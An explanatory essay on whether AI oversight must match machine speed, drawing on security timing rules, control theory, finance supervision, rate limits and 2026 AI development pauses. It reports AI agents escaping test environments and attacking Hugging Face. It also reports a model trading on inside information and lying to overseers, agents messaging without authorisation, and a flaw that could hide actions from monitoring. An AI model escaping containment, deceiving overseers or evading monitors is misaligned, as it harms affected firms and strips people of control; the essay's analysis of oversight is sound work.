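# Must Oversight Run at the Speed of AI? Security, Governance and Audit

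## What it means for oversight to keep pace

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it does and being able to correct or stop it. The overseer may be a person, a team, an institution or another program. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight more strictly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), as at least one person monitoring the system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Oversight takes time, but an agent can work at machine speed, in milliseconds to minutes, without waiting for a person to decide. Security teams, financial supervisors, lawmakers and auditors therefore all face the question of whether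 they must become equally fast.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later used logs to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. After the attack, the National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* pointed out that most frameworks for governing AI assume a person can observe, evaluate and intervene.

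The complaint that AI is too fast can mean that a single action takes effect before anyone can respond, that there are too many actions to review even if each one is slow, or that the abilities of AI systems change faster than the rules for their use. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Extra reviewers cannot stop a payment that clears in a second, and a program that blocks forbidden actions in milliseconds is little help if legislators wrote the list of forbidden actions for an older technology.

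### Quick actions and the timing rule

For quick actions, computer security has a simple test. Winn Schwartau, a writer on information warfare, published it in a journal article, *Time-based security explained* (1998), and then in a book, *Time Based Security* (1999). By his own account in Times Higher Education, he and a companion worked it out on bar napkins one cold afternoon in Warsaw. Nobody can measure how strong a defensive wall is, he reasoned, but anybody can time an alarm and the response to it. A system counts as protected if

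P > D + R

P is protection time, the time a harmful process takes to do serious damage. D is detection time, from the start of the harmful act to the moment the overseer recognises it. R is reaction time, from recognition to an effective response.

In an invented example, an intruder needs 30 minutes to get from a company's first infected computer to its critical data. The alarm goes off after 5 minutes and the on-call team needs another 45 to respond, so it acts at minute 50, 20 minutes after the intruder reaches the data. Even with instant detection, the team would be 15 minutes late. The company could instead have a program isolate the infected computers within 1 minute of the alarm. Or it could put more barriers between the parts of its network, so that the intruder needs 60 minutes to reach the data and the same team can respond in time.

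| Case (times in minutes) | P | D | R | D + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call team | 30 | 5 | 45 | 50 | Fails by 20 |
| Instant alarm, same team | 30 | 0 | 45 | 45 | Fails by 15 |
| Automatic isolation | 30 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Holds, 24 to spare |
| Slower network, same team | 60 | 5 | 45 | 50 | Holds, 10 to spare |
| Attacker five times as fast, automatic isolation | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Fails, no margin |
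| Attacker five times as fast, slower network and automatic isolation | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Holds, 6 to spare |

Neither change alone is enough against the faster attacker. The on-call team no longer affects the outcome, and most of the remaining delay is in detection.

Isolating a computer is a form of containment that stops the spread before anyone understands the cause. It is a pre-authorised action, and can happen within a minute only because people made the decision beforehand. Schwartau thought reaction was the most neglected part of security. In a later article, he advised administrators to get management's agreement in advance that under condition A they will take reaction B first and call the managers and lawyers afterwards. He had seen companies come to a standstill during an attack because they had no such policy.

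Protection time is the hardest of the three to know. Schwartau advised assuming that it is zero, which leaves the exposure time, E = D + R. In his own network example, detection takes 10 seconds, notifying someone 2 minutes, getting that person to the right place 5 minutes and fixing the fault 2 minutes. The owner then has to ask how much damage an intruder could do with 9 minutes and 10 seconds of unlimited access. A faster attacker needs less time to reach the target and can do more in each minute of exposure. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) quotes one measured case in which an AI-assisted intruder moved through a network in 27 seconds.

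There is little field data on these times. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of breaches up to 2016 and found 1,795 cases of hacking or malware. Only 150 gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days, and only 5 gave an exact time until data left the victim's systems. The sample is old and probably unrepresentative. Still, where discovery takes months, cutting the reaction time from 45 minutes to 1 achieves nothing. Delay can also do harm that the inequality leaves out, because a late correction can push a fluctuating system further off course.

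### Too many actions to review

Suppose a company's agents together take 100 actions a second and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Every second then creates 100 × 30 = 3,000 seconds of review work, so the company needs 3,000 reviewers on duty at all times. If each reviewer works 40 hours a week, it would have to employ 12,600 of them to provide that coverage around the clock.

If it puts only 2,000 reviewers on duty, they clear about 67 actions a second and the backlog grows by about 33 a second. After an hour, 120,000 actions are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait half an hour for a reviewer. Too much volume therefore makes detection slow, even if no single action was especially quick.

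Faster reviewers would not solve this problem, so the company has to reduce the number of actions that need a person's attention. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) recommends formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter approaches where the risk is lower. If a program passes only one action in a thousand to a person, three reviewers are enough for the invented company, but nobody looks at the other 999, and oversight depends on how well the program chooses. Online platforms have used a similar arrangement for years. As Verfassungsblog (2025) describes it, an automated system may make the first decision on whether a post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, and EU law brings in qualified staff only afterwards.

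Volume was less of a problem in the July attack than 17,600 actions may sound. Over the four and a half days of the reconstruction, they average one every 22 seconds. The real pace must have been uneven, and some actions left no recoverable trace, but two people reading without a break could have kept up with that average if they had first known which actions to read.

### Capabilities that change faster than rules

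Scholars of regulation speak of a pacing problem when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The EU's AI Act is the obvious example. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, but lawmakers have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the latter more than seven years after the proposal. Agents came into wide use in the meantime, and they fit the Act badly. For instance, the Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. The paper objects that this assessment is one-off or periodic, while an agent may regularly change its behaviour in ways that call for a new one.

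AI development appears to be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at the AI company Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities models use in AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. This matters for any rule that applies only above a certain level of capability.

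Automatic isolation and more reviewers don't help here. Legislators can try to write rules faster. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) calls for statutes that set firm deadlines for the responsible agency, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses them. The alternative is for developers to slow down.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automation usually describe a person's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system makes and carries out decisions. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and may intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input. Human Rights Watch defined all three for weapons in 2012 as a robot that fires only on a human command, one whose operator can override it, and one that selects targets and fires with no human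 involvement.

A person in the loop always meets the timing rule, because a harmful action does not begin until that person approves it. However, every harmless action must also wait for approval. Gardhouse and colleagues note that such oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. A person on the loop does not slow the agent down, but must both detect a harmful action and react to it within the protection time. According to the EDPS, the operator must have sufficient time to react. Operators also tend to trust the machine's output too readily.

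In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of US Northern Command, told senators that some systems had to move from "in" to "on" the loop so that decisions could come at "the speed of relevance".

A person on the loop also needs a way to intervene that works. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must give the people in charge a stop button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents. An emergency switch that trips on certain events works only if someone has foreseen those events, and an agent may already have done something irreversible, leaving no safe state to return to.

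The three labels are imprecise, because which one applies depends on the decision in question. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case against the whole vocabulary, uses adaptive cruise control as an example. The driver is in the loop for deciding whether to switch the system on and how to steer, but on the loop for deciding how fast to go and how far to stay behind the next car. DiNapoli adds that the labels set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement and ignore the choices people make beforehand. Automatic isolation supports this last point, because the security team is out of the loop each time the program cuts off a computer, even though the team approved such actions when it set the policy.

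### Five functions and their timescales

Oversight includes at least five functions, and the usual time for each differs enormously.

An alarm can detect a pattern it was set up to catch in seconds, but detection can take months when nobody knows what to look for. According to War on the Rocks's *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents had been visible inside the company since May 2026, but their significance became clear only after a security alert in July.

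Containment takes seconds or minutes if a machine carries out a pre-authorised action, and hours or days if people must first work out what to do. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, 2026).

Judging means establishing what happened, who is responsible and whether the act was wrong. This usually takes days to months. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own investigation concerned the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Fuller accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune,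 2026). The outside analysis covered one week of events and appeared more than six weeks after that week ended.

Repairing can take minutes or months. OpenAI began to revoke the affected passwords and keys on 19 July. Revoking them is quick once someone knows which ones are affected, but rebuilding a compromised system takes far longer, and some harm, such as the publication of a secret, cannot be undone.

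Making rules takes months to years, though governments can act faster when they skip the legislature. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who find this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes.

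Only detection and containment have to happen within the protection time. Judgment can come later, unless a mistaken containment would itself do serious harm, such as when a program cuts off a hospital's network on a false alarm. Three positions differ on how much of each function to hand to machines. The first is to speed up the overseers, following Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's principle of "temporal parity", which requires enforcement to run as fast as the AI systems it governs. The second is to slow the AI systems down until security, governance and risk management are ready, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano advises in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). The third is to speed up only enforcement, so that people take their time over the rules and machines apply them at once.

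## The case for oversight at machine speed

The idea that overseers must keep up with machines is older than AI agents. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) compares a person controlling a fast machine to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can stop the car. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, thought people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. This can happen even when the machine isn't fast. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that nobody will buy the bottles.

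The current argument for machine-speed oversight rests on three premises:

1. Harm can be complete before a person decides what to do.
2. Competition stops anyone from slowing the AI systems down.
3. Fixed rules fail against adversaries that adapt.

The conclusion is that machines must take over detection and the first response. If people are too slow and nobody can slow the systems, detection and response have to speed up, but this alone would justify only an automatic device as simple as a fuse. The argument that the overseer needs AI depends on the claim about adversaries, who can learn where a fixed threshold lies and stay just below it.

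### Banks and their supervisors

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann defend all three premises for finance. In an article for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they write that the authorities can do "little, or nothing" to slow the private sector's move towards autonomous AI. A bank that adopts AI gets better at trading, customer service and managing risk, so its competitors must follow or lose business. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann argue that human experts cannot effectively oversee AI at machine speed, and that firms can gain an advantage over competitors by removing them. They therefore doubt promises that a person will always make the important decisions.

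Supervisors do not face the same pressure as firms to adopt AI. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, points out that a firm that shuns AI earns lower profits and its managers earn less, while a supervisor that shuns it suffers no comparable loss. Supervision still relies largely on periodic reports, inspections and conversations, and supervisors may be reading reports that a bank's AI wrote.

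Bank rules are public and change slowly, so an AI can be optimised against them. It can look for ways to borrow that do not show up as borrowing, or adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test without reducing the underlying risk. Both can be legal. Fines and lost bonuses also deter less than they used to, because they have no effect on a program. The supervisor has to control the bank, which in turn has to control its AI.

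Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profits. When the researchers gave it inside information, the model traded on that information and then lied to its overseers. So telling a model to obey the law does not ensure that it will. However, the experiment does not show that a fixed rule enforced from outside, such as a block on trading that company's shares, would have failed.

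They propose that supervisors have their own AI in their supervisory divisions. A direct link to the banks' AI would let an authority test how a bank's system responds to a shock or a new rule. Their VoxEU column *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges* also proposes crisis facilities that can "respond at machine speed", because existing ones mostly wait for human decisions and even committee meetings.

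This will be hard to do well. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so most authorities would depend on outside vendors. Danielsson warns that supervisors who use the same few models as the banks will have the same blind spots. An automatic facility also needs a trigger set in advance, which a bank's AI could optimise against just as it does against other rules.

### Attackers and companies' own agents

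Cyberattackers have no reason to slow down for defenders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about the scale of attacks than about new kinds of attack. Banks share cloud services, operating systems and open-source software, so an attacker whose AI finds one flaw may be able to exploit it at many institutions at once. The note therefore recommends "machine-speed defense", in which AI would flag abnormal behaviour, sort alerts, isolate compromised systems and look for flaws before attackers find them.

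The recommendation is more cautious than the phrase suggests. Adrian and colleagues propose seven policy actions for national authorities:

- including AI-enabled threats in financial surveillance
- stronger oversight of AI and cloud suppliers
- coordination with other sectors, such as energy and telecommunications
- simulation exercises
- standard incident reports
- international coordination
- enough money and staff to monitor advanced AI

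None of the seven requires a bank to automate its defences. The authors want machine-speed tools "where appropriate", alongside barriers inside networks, recovery plans and cooperation between governments and firms. They also doubt that AI will fully offset the attackers' gains. AI needs good data, integration and governance, which many firms lack, and it can give attackers new ways in.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi apply the argument to a company's own AI. They consider it an "architectural impossibility" for a person to notice a problem, evaluate it, escalate it and act within 27 seconds. In their proposed system, a program would take less than 100 milliseconds to permit, modify or deny an action, or to pause it for human review. They have not built a prototype, so nobody knows whether it would meet that target or how much legitimate work it would block.

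### A model of delayed correction

Control theory offers a more exact version of the claim that slow overseers fail. Suppose that harm x grows by a factor a in each step of time, say a minute. The overseer sees the harm as it was d steps ago and removes k times that amount:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−d)

With no delay (d = 0), each step multiplies harm by a − k. The overseer can then control any rate of growth by setting k close to a.

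With a delay of one step (d = 1), a strong correction can backfire. To find out when the harm dies away, try a solution of the form x(t) = λᵗ. This gives

λ² − aλ + k = 0

The two roots add up to a and multiply to k. Harm dies away only if both roots have a size below 1. For harm that grows when left alone (a > 1), there are two cases:

- If k is greater than a²/4, the roots are complex numbers of size √k. The harm swings up and down, and the swings shrink only if k < 1.
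- If k is a²/4 or less, the roots are real and the larger one is (a + √(a² − 4k))/2. This is below 1 only if a < 2 and k > a − 1.

The two cases combine into one condition:

a − 1 < k < 1

The overseer must remove enough harm to outweigh its growth without overshooting. A suitable k exists only if a < 2, so if harm doubles in every step, no correction of this kind can control it with a delay of even one step.

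For example, if harm starts at 100 and grows by 50% per step, k must lie between 0.5 and 1. Negative values mean the overseer has overcorrected, for instance by locking out legitimate users.

| Correction k | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 7 | Step 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 150 | 218 | 291 | 388 | 516 | Too weak, harm keeps growing |
| 0.6 | 100 | 150 | 158 | 111 | 60 | 23 | Harm dies away |
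| 1.1 | 100 | 150 | 8 | −181 | −18 | 218 | Too strong, swings get larger |

S. A. Kuruklis worked out the exact conditions for longer delays in 1994. Niamsup and Lenbury (2008), in *The Asymptotic Stability of xn+1 − a2xn−1 + bxn−k = 0*, restate his theorem. They found a mistake in his proof but confirmed the result, which implies that a suitable k exists only if

a < (d + 1)/d

This is the same as saying that growth per step must be less than 1/d. Harm that grows by 10% a minute therefore needs a delay under 10 minutes. (If the model runs in steps of one second instead, the limit comes out at about 10.5 minutes.)

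Well before that limit, the overseer has little room for error. With a delay of 1 minute, it can remove anything from 10% to 100% of the harm it saw. By the theorem, this range narrows to 10–24% at 5 minutes and 10–11.6% at 9 minutes. An overseer that does not know the growth rate precisely would probably miss such a narrow range.

Delay matters much less when harm does not compound. According to an older result quoted in *Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006), any delay is tolerable if harm persists without growing (a = 1) and the correction is small enough. By the formula in that result, an overseer who is an hour behind can still safely remove up to about 2.6% of the observed harm each minute.

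The model leaves out several things that would allow a slower overseer. For example, it assumes that the overseer only reacts to an old observation. An overseer that knows the growth rate and remembers its own recent corrections could predict the current harm and act on the prediction, but it would also magnify its errors. If harm grows by 10% a minute and the last measurement is 30 minutes old, an error in that measurement becomes about 17 times as large in the prediction (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17).

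Better prediction cannot remove this problem. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) studied a person balancing a stick on one hand. They proved that any linear controller amplifies measurement noise by at least e^(pτ) in the worst case, where p is the rate at which a small tilt grows and τ is the delay. Human delay in this task is about 0.3 seconds. If the person watches the top of the stick, the minimum amplification is about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre and about 6.5 for one of 25 centimetres, which falls faster and is harder to balance.

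The overseer can also limit growth beforehand. If barriers inside a network cut the growth of harm from 10% to 2% a minute, the tolerable delay rises from 10 minutes to 50. The model doesn't cover a complete shutdown, which stops the process instead of correcting it in proportion. A shutdown can still stop the process after 30 minutes, but at 10% growth the harm is by then 17 times what it was at the start. If the harm is irreversible, the overseer has to act within the protection time.

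### Which functions have to be fast

The model covers only how soon an overseer sees harm and starts to reduce it. It doesn't cover assigning blame or passing laws. At most, it supports the weak claim that detection and containment must be fast, not the strong claim that every function of oversight must be fast, including judgment, repair and rulemaking.

Adrian and colleagues hold the weak claim. They want faster detection and isolation, but they would keep "strong human oversight", and most of their other recommendations are for ordinary institutional work.

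Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi apply their principle of temporal parity to every decision to permit or block an action. Their system would also record evidence for auditors as it runs. They want machine learning to recommend changes to a company's policies when threats or laws change, but authorised people would set the policies, thresholds and exceptions, so the rules could change at human speed.

Danielsson and Uthemann come closer to the strong claim. Their Systemic Risk Centre article calls periodic reports and inspections too slow for an AI-driven financial system and proposes supervision in real time. Real-time supervision would speed up some judgments as well as the response to a crisis. They do not ask for machines to write the rules. Speed also would not solve every problem they care about, because the weaknesses behind a financial crisis, according to Danielsson, build up over years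 where nobody is looking.

The software engineer Rahul Chandel put the case most broadly in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that governance "must move at machine speed too" because AI makes millions of decisions a second. A reader objected that governance requires the governors to be separate from the governed, and that law and ethics need interpretation. Chandel replied with a weaker claim. He said he had meant routine compliance, such as fraud detection and transaction monitoring, and that in high-stakes cases the system should halt and pass the case to a person.

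### Whether anyone can slow the systems

The premise about competition is the easiest of the three to dispute. Danielsson and Uthemann give a plausible reason for it, but they do not measure how often competition has defeated attempts to slow AI down. Their formal model of a financial crisis does not test the premise either, because the model assumes that AI investors always get out in time and human investors only sometimes do.

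Competition explains why a bank would not slow down alone, but a regulator could still impose the same limit on every bank, as circuit breakers do when they suspend trading for everyone. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that the authorities cannot simply turn AI off because financial firms depend on it to function, a shutdown might cause more disruption, and the AI might anticipate and adapt to the attempt. These are good objections to an off switch, but weaker objections to a limit on how quickly an AI may trade or make payments.

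Such limits are harder to impose across borders, because a strict country may lose business to a lenient one. Partly for this reason, Adrian and colleagues recommend coordinated rules, so that safety does not depend on the "weakest-link jurisdiction".

They also describe how Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from public release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic instead gave selected technology and financial firms access for defensive work. OpenAI announced models with broadly similar abilities shortly afterwards. The episode supports both sides, because a company can choose to slow down, but its restraint may gain only a little time if competitors do not join in. Adrian and colleagues conclude that governments cannot rely on restricted access alone. Governments can also impose restraint, as the US Commerce Department did with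 its export controls in June.

Chandel's own experience also counts against the premise. His team ran a messaging platform that sent two million notifications a second in 47 markets, and European requirements once paused the whole operation for several weeks. This shows that regulation can stop a fast automated system when a company has to comply, although Chandel tells the story as a complaint about slow governance.

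Even proposals for machine-speed oversight slow some things down. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi would cap the number of requests an AI system may make and hold ambiguous actions until a person has reviewed them. The barriers in the IMF note lengthen the protection time.

The case for oversight at machine speed therefore depends largely on who controls the system. In the July attack, OpenAI could have controlled how fast its agents ran, but Hugging Face could not. A defender facing someone else's AI has to rely on barriers and a fast response, so the case for automatic containment is strong in that situation. A company that runs its own agents can either speed up its oversight or slow the agents down, and it needs a reason to choose faster oversight.

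## The case for slowing the AI systems instead

If overseers cannot keep up with a system, someone can limit how fast it acts, how much it does in total or what it can reach. This lengthens the protection time. Banks and stock exchanges already use such limits. Slowing AI development is much harder, though OpenAI and Anthropic tried it briefly in 2026.

### Why a cap limits the loss

Suppose an AI agent buys advertising for a company and starts spending the money on worthless clicks. The most it can lose is

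loss ≤ r × (D + R)

where r is the amount it may spend per minute, and D and R are the detection and reaction times. If people need 40 minutes to notice the problem and stop the agent, an agent allowed to spend 500 a minute can lose 20,000. One capped at 50 can lose 2,000, although nobody has become any faster.

This is the timing rule in another form. If the company considers a loss of L serious, the protection time is L/r, and the rule P > D + R becomes

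r < L/(D + R)

For a serious loss of 5,000 and a response time of 40 minutes, the cap has to be below 125 a minute.

Many rate limits let unused allowance build up. An agent that has saved 1,000 can use it all at once, which raises the possible loss from 2,000 to 3,000. Twenty agents with a cap of 50 a minute each can lose 40,000 between them, so the company should also cap the group. A rate limit also does little if nobody notices the problem. The breaches in Farhang and Grossklags's sample took an average of 198 days to discover, and in that time 50 a minute adds up to more than 14 million. A total budget of 5,000 would prevent this even if nobody ever looked.

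A spending cap works only for harm that grows with spending. An agent can publish a password without spending anything, so the company has to limit what the agent can access, for example by withholding the password or internet access. Caps also delay legitimate work. If the company sometimes needs to spend 80 a minute, a cap of 50 holds back purchases worth 30 every minute, unless someone can raise the cap for an hour.

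### Payments and stock exchanges

UK law used to give banks only until the end of the next business day to complete most payments, which left little time to check a suspicious one. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to wait until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must find those grounds by the end of the next business day, and may use the delay only to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay and pay any interest or charges that result. All other payments go through at the usual speed.

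The effect of this power is hard to separate from that of another change, because three weeks earlier the UK began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of such fraud. The trade body UK Finance put losses from this fraud at £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier.

A delay can also be useful when it is far too short for a person to act in. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This protects investors who have asked IEX to keep their orders in line with the market price. When the price changes on another exchange, a fast trader may try to trade with such an order at the old price. IEX receives price information without the delay, so it can update the investor's order before the fast trader's order arrives.

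Edwin Hu, an economist at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, studied IEX's launch as a full exchange in 2016 and found no sign that its delay had harmed the wider market. But the effects of a delay depend on its design. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds that did not apply to certain orders from traders who offer prices to others. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that trading costs rose across the market.

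IEX's delay still leaves the fastest trader ahead of the second fastest. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a way to remove the reward for being fastest. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so whoever reacts first to news can trade at the old price, even if rivals are only a millionth of a second behind. The economists studied two investments that track the same US share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Traders spent heavily on speed, and between 2005 and 2011 the typical duration of a price gap between the two investments fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from exploiting a gap hardly changed.

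Under their proposal, called frequent batch auctions, the exchange would collect orders for a short interval τ, such as 100 milliseconds, and execute them together at a single price. A trader who is faster than the others by a time δ benefits only if the news arrives in the last δ of the interval, which happens in a fraction δ/τ of cases. For a lead of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, that is one case in a thousand. In the other cases everyone has the news in time, so traders must compete by offering a better price.

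The evidence for the benefits is mostly indirect. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill used message records from the London Stock Exchange to estimate that ending these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The proposal is relevant beyond finance because it reduces the competitive pressure to be fast, which a cap on a single firm cannot do.

### The call to pace AI development

Rate limits deal with single actions and their volume. Slowing AI development is a remedy for the pacing problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

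AI that does AI research could widen this gap. It produces more code and experiments to review, and human researchers may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Safety research may also be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. But automation could also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave detailed logs and people can monitor them continuously. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert controls, among other things. Data of this kind is needed to judge how much slowing is necessary.

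On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reprints the text and counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the option of slowing down if it ever becomes necessary, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet.

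OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. But by one count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed it, so the letter does not show what most employees at these companies think.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was the July attack, which had shown him what badly behaved agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

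Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it to work on alignment (making models behave as people intend). His plan would first place outside evaluators in each company, then have companies in democratic countries coordinate with each other, and then have governments do so worldwide.

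He followed this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law. One of its proposals is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help develop its successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, a qualified agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt.

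The waiting period limits how often AI can improve itself. If each model has to wait w days before it helps build the next, a chain of models can grow by at most about 365/w steps a year, which is six steps for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait. The real number would be lower because training also takes time. But the rule does not limit the size of each step, so Amodei also wants regulators to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He leaves it to an agency to set those thresholds.

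OpenAI published a similar proposal on the same day. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to compute but does not directly measure whether a model is dangerous or whether anyone can monitor it.

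### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July attack had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). None of the pauses that year stopped all work at either company.

| Company | What it paused or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
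| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, announced in November | General release of some advanced models | Until safeguards meet its standards |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Use of newly trained frontier models to develop their successors | 14 days for each model, except for safety work |

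OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. This is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful.

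It is weaker evidence that the systems are now secure. METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared in October.

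Anthropic described its delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as recently as 9 November.

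It is unclear how much any of this slowed AI progress. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the January model might partly make up for the delay. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Rivals, attackers and the cost of waiting

The most common objection is competition. Axios compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

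In an invented version, two AI companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other company does, racing pays 1 more than slowing down, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. A penalty f for racing changes this if

q × f > 1

where q is the chance that a regulator catches the company that races. If regulators catch only one in four, the penalty has to be greater than 4. A shared limit therefore needs both a penalty and a reliable way to see what companies are doing.

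AI companies have some reason to slow down alone, because their own agents can harm them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so. But their pauses were short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

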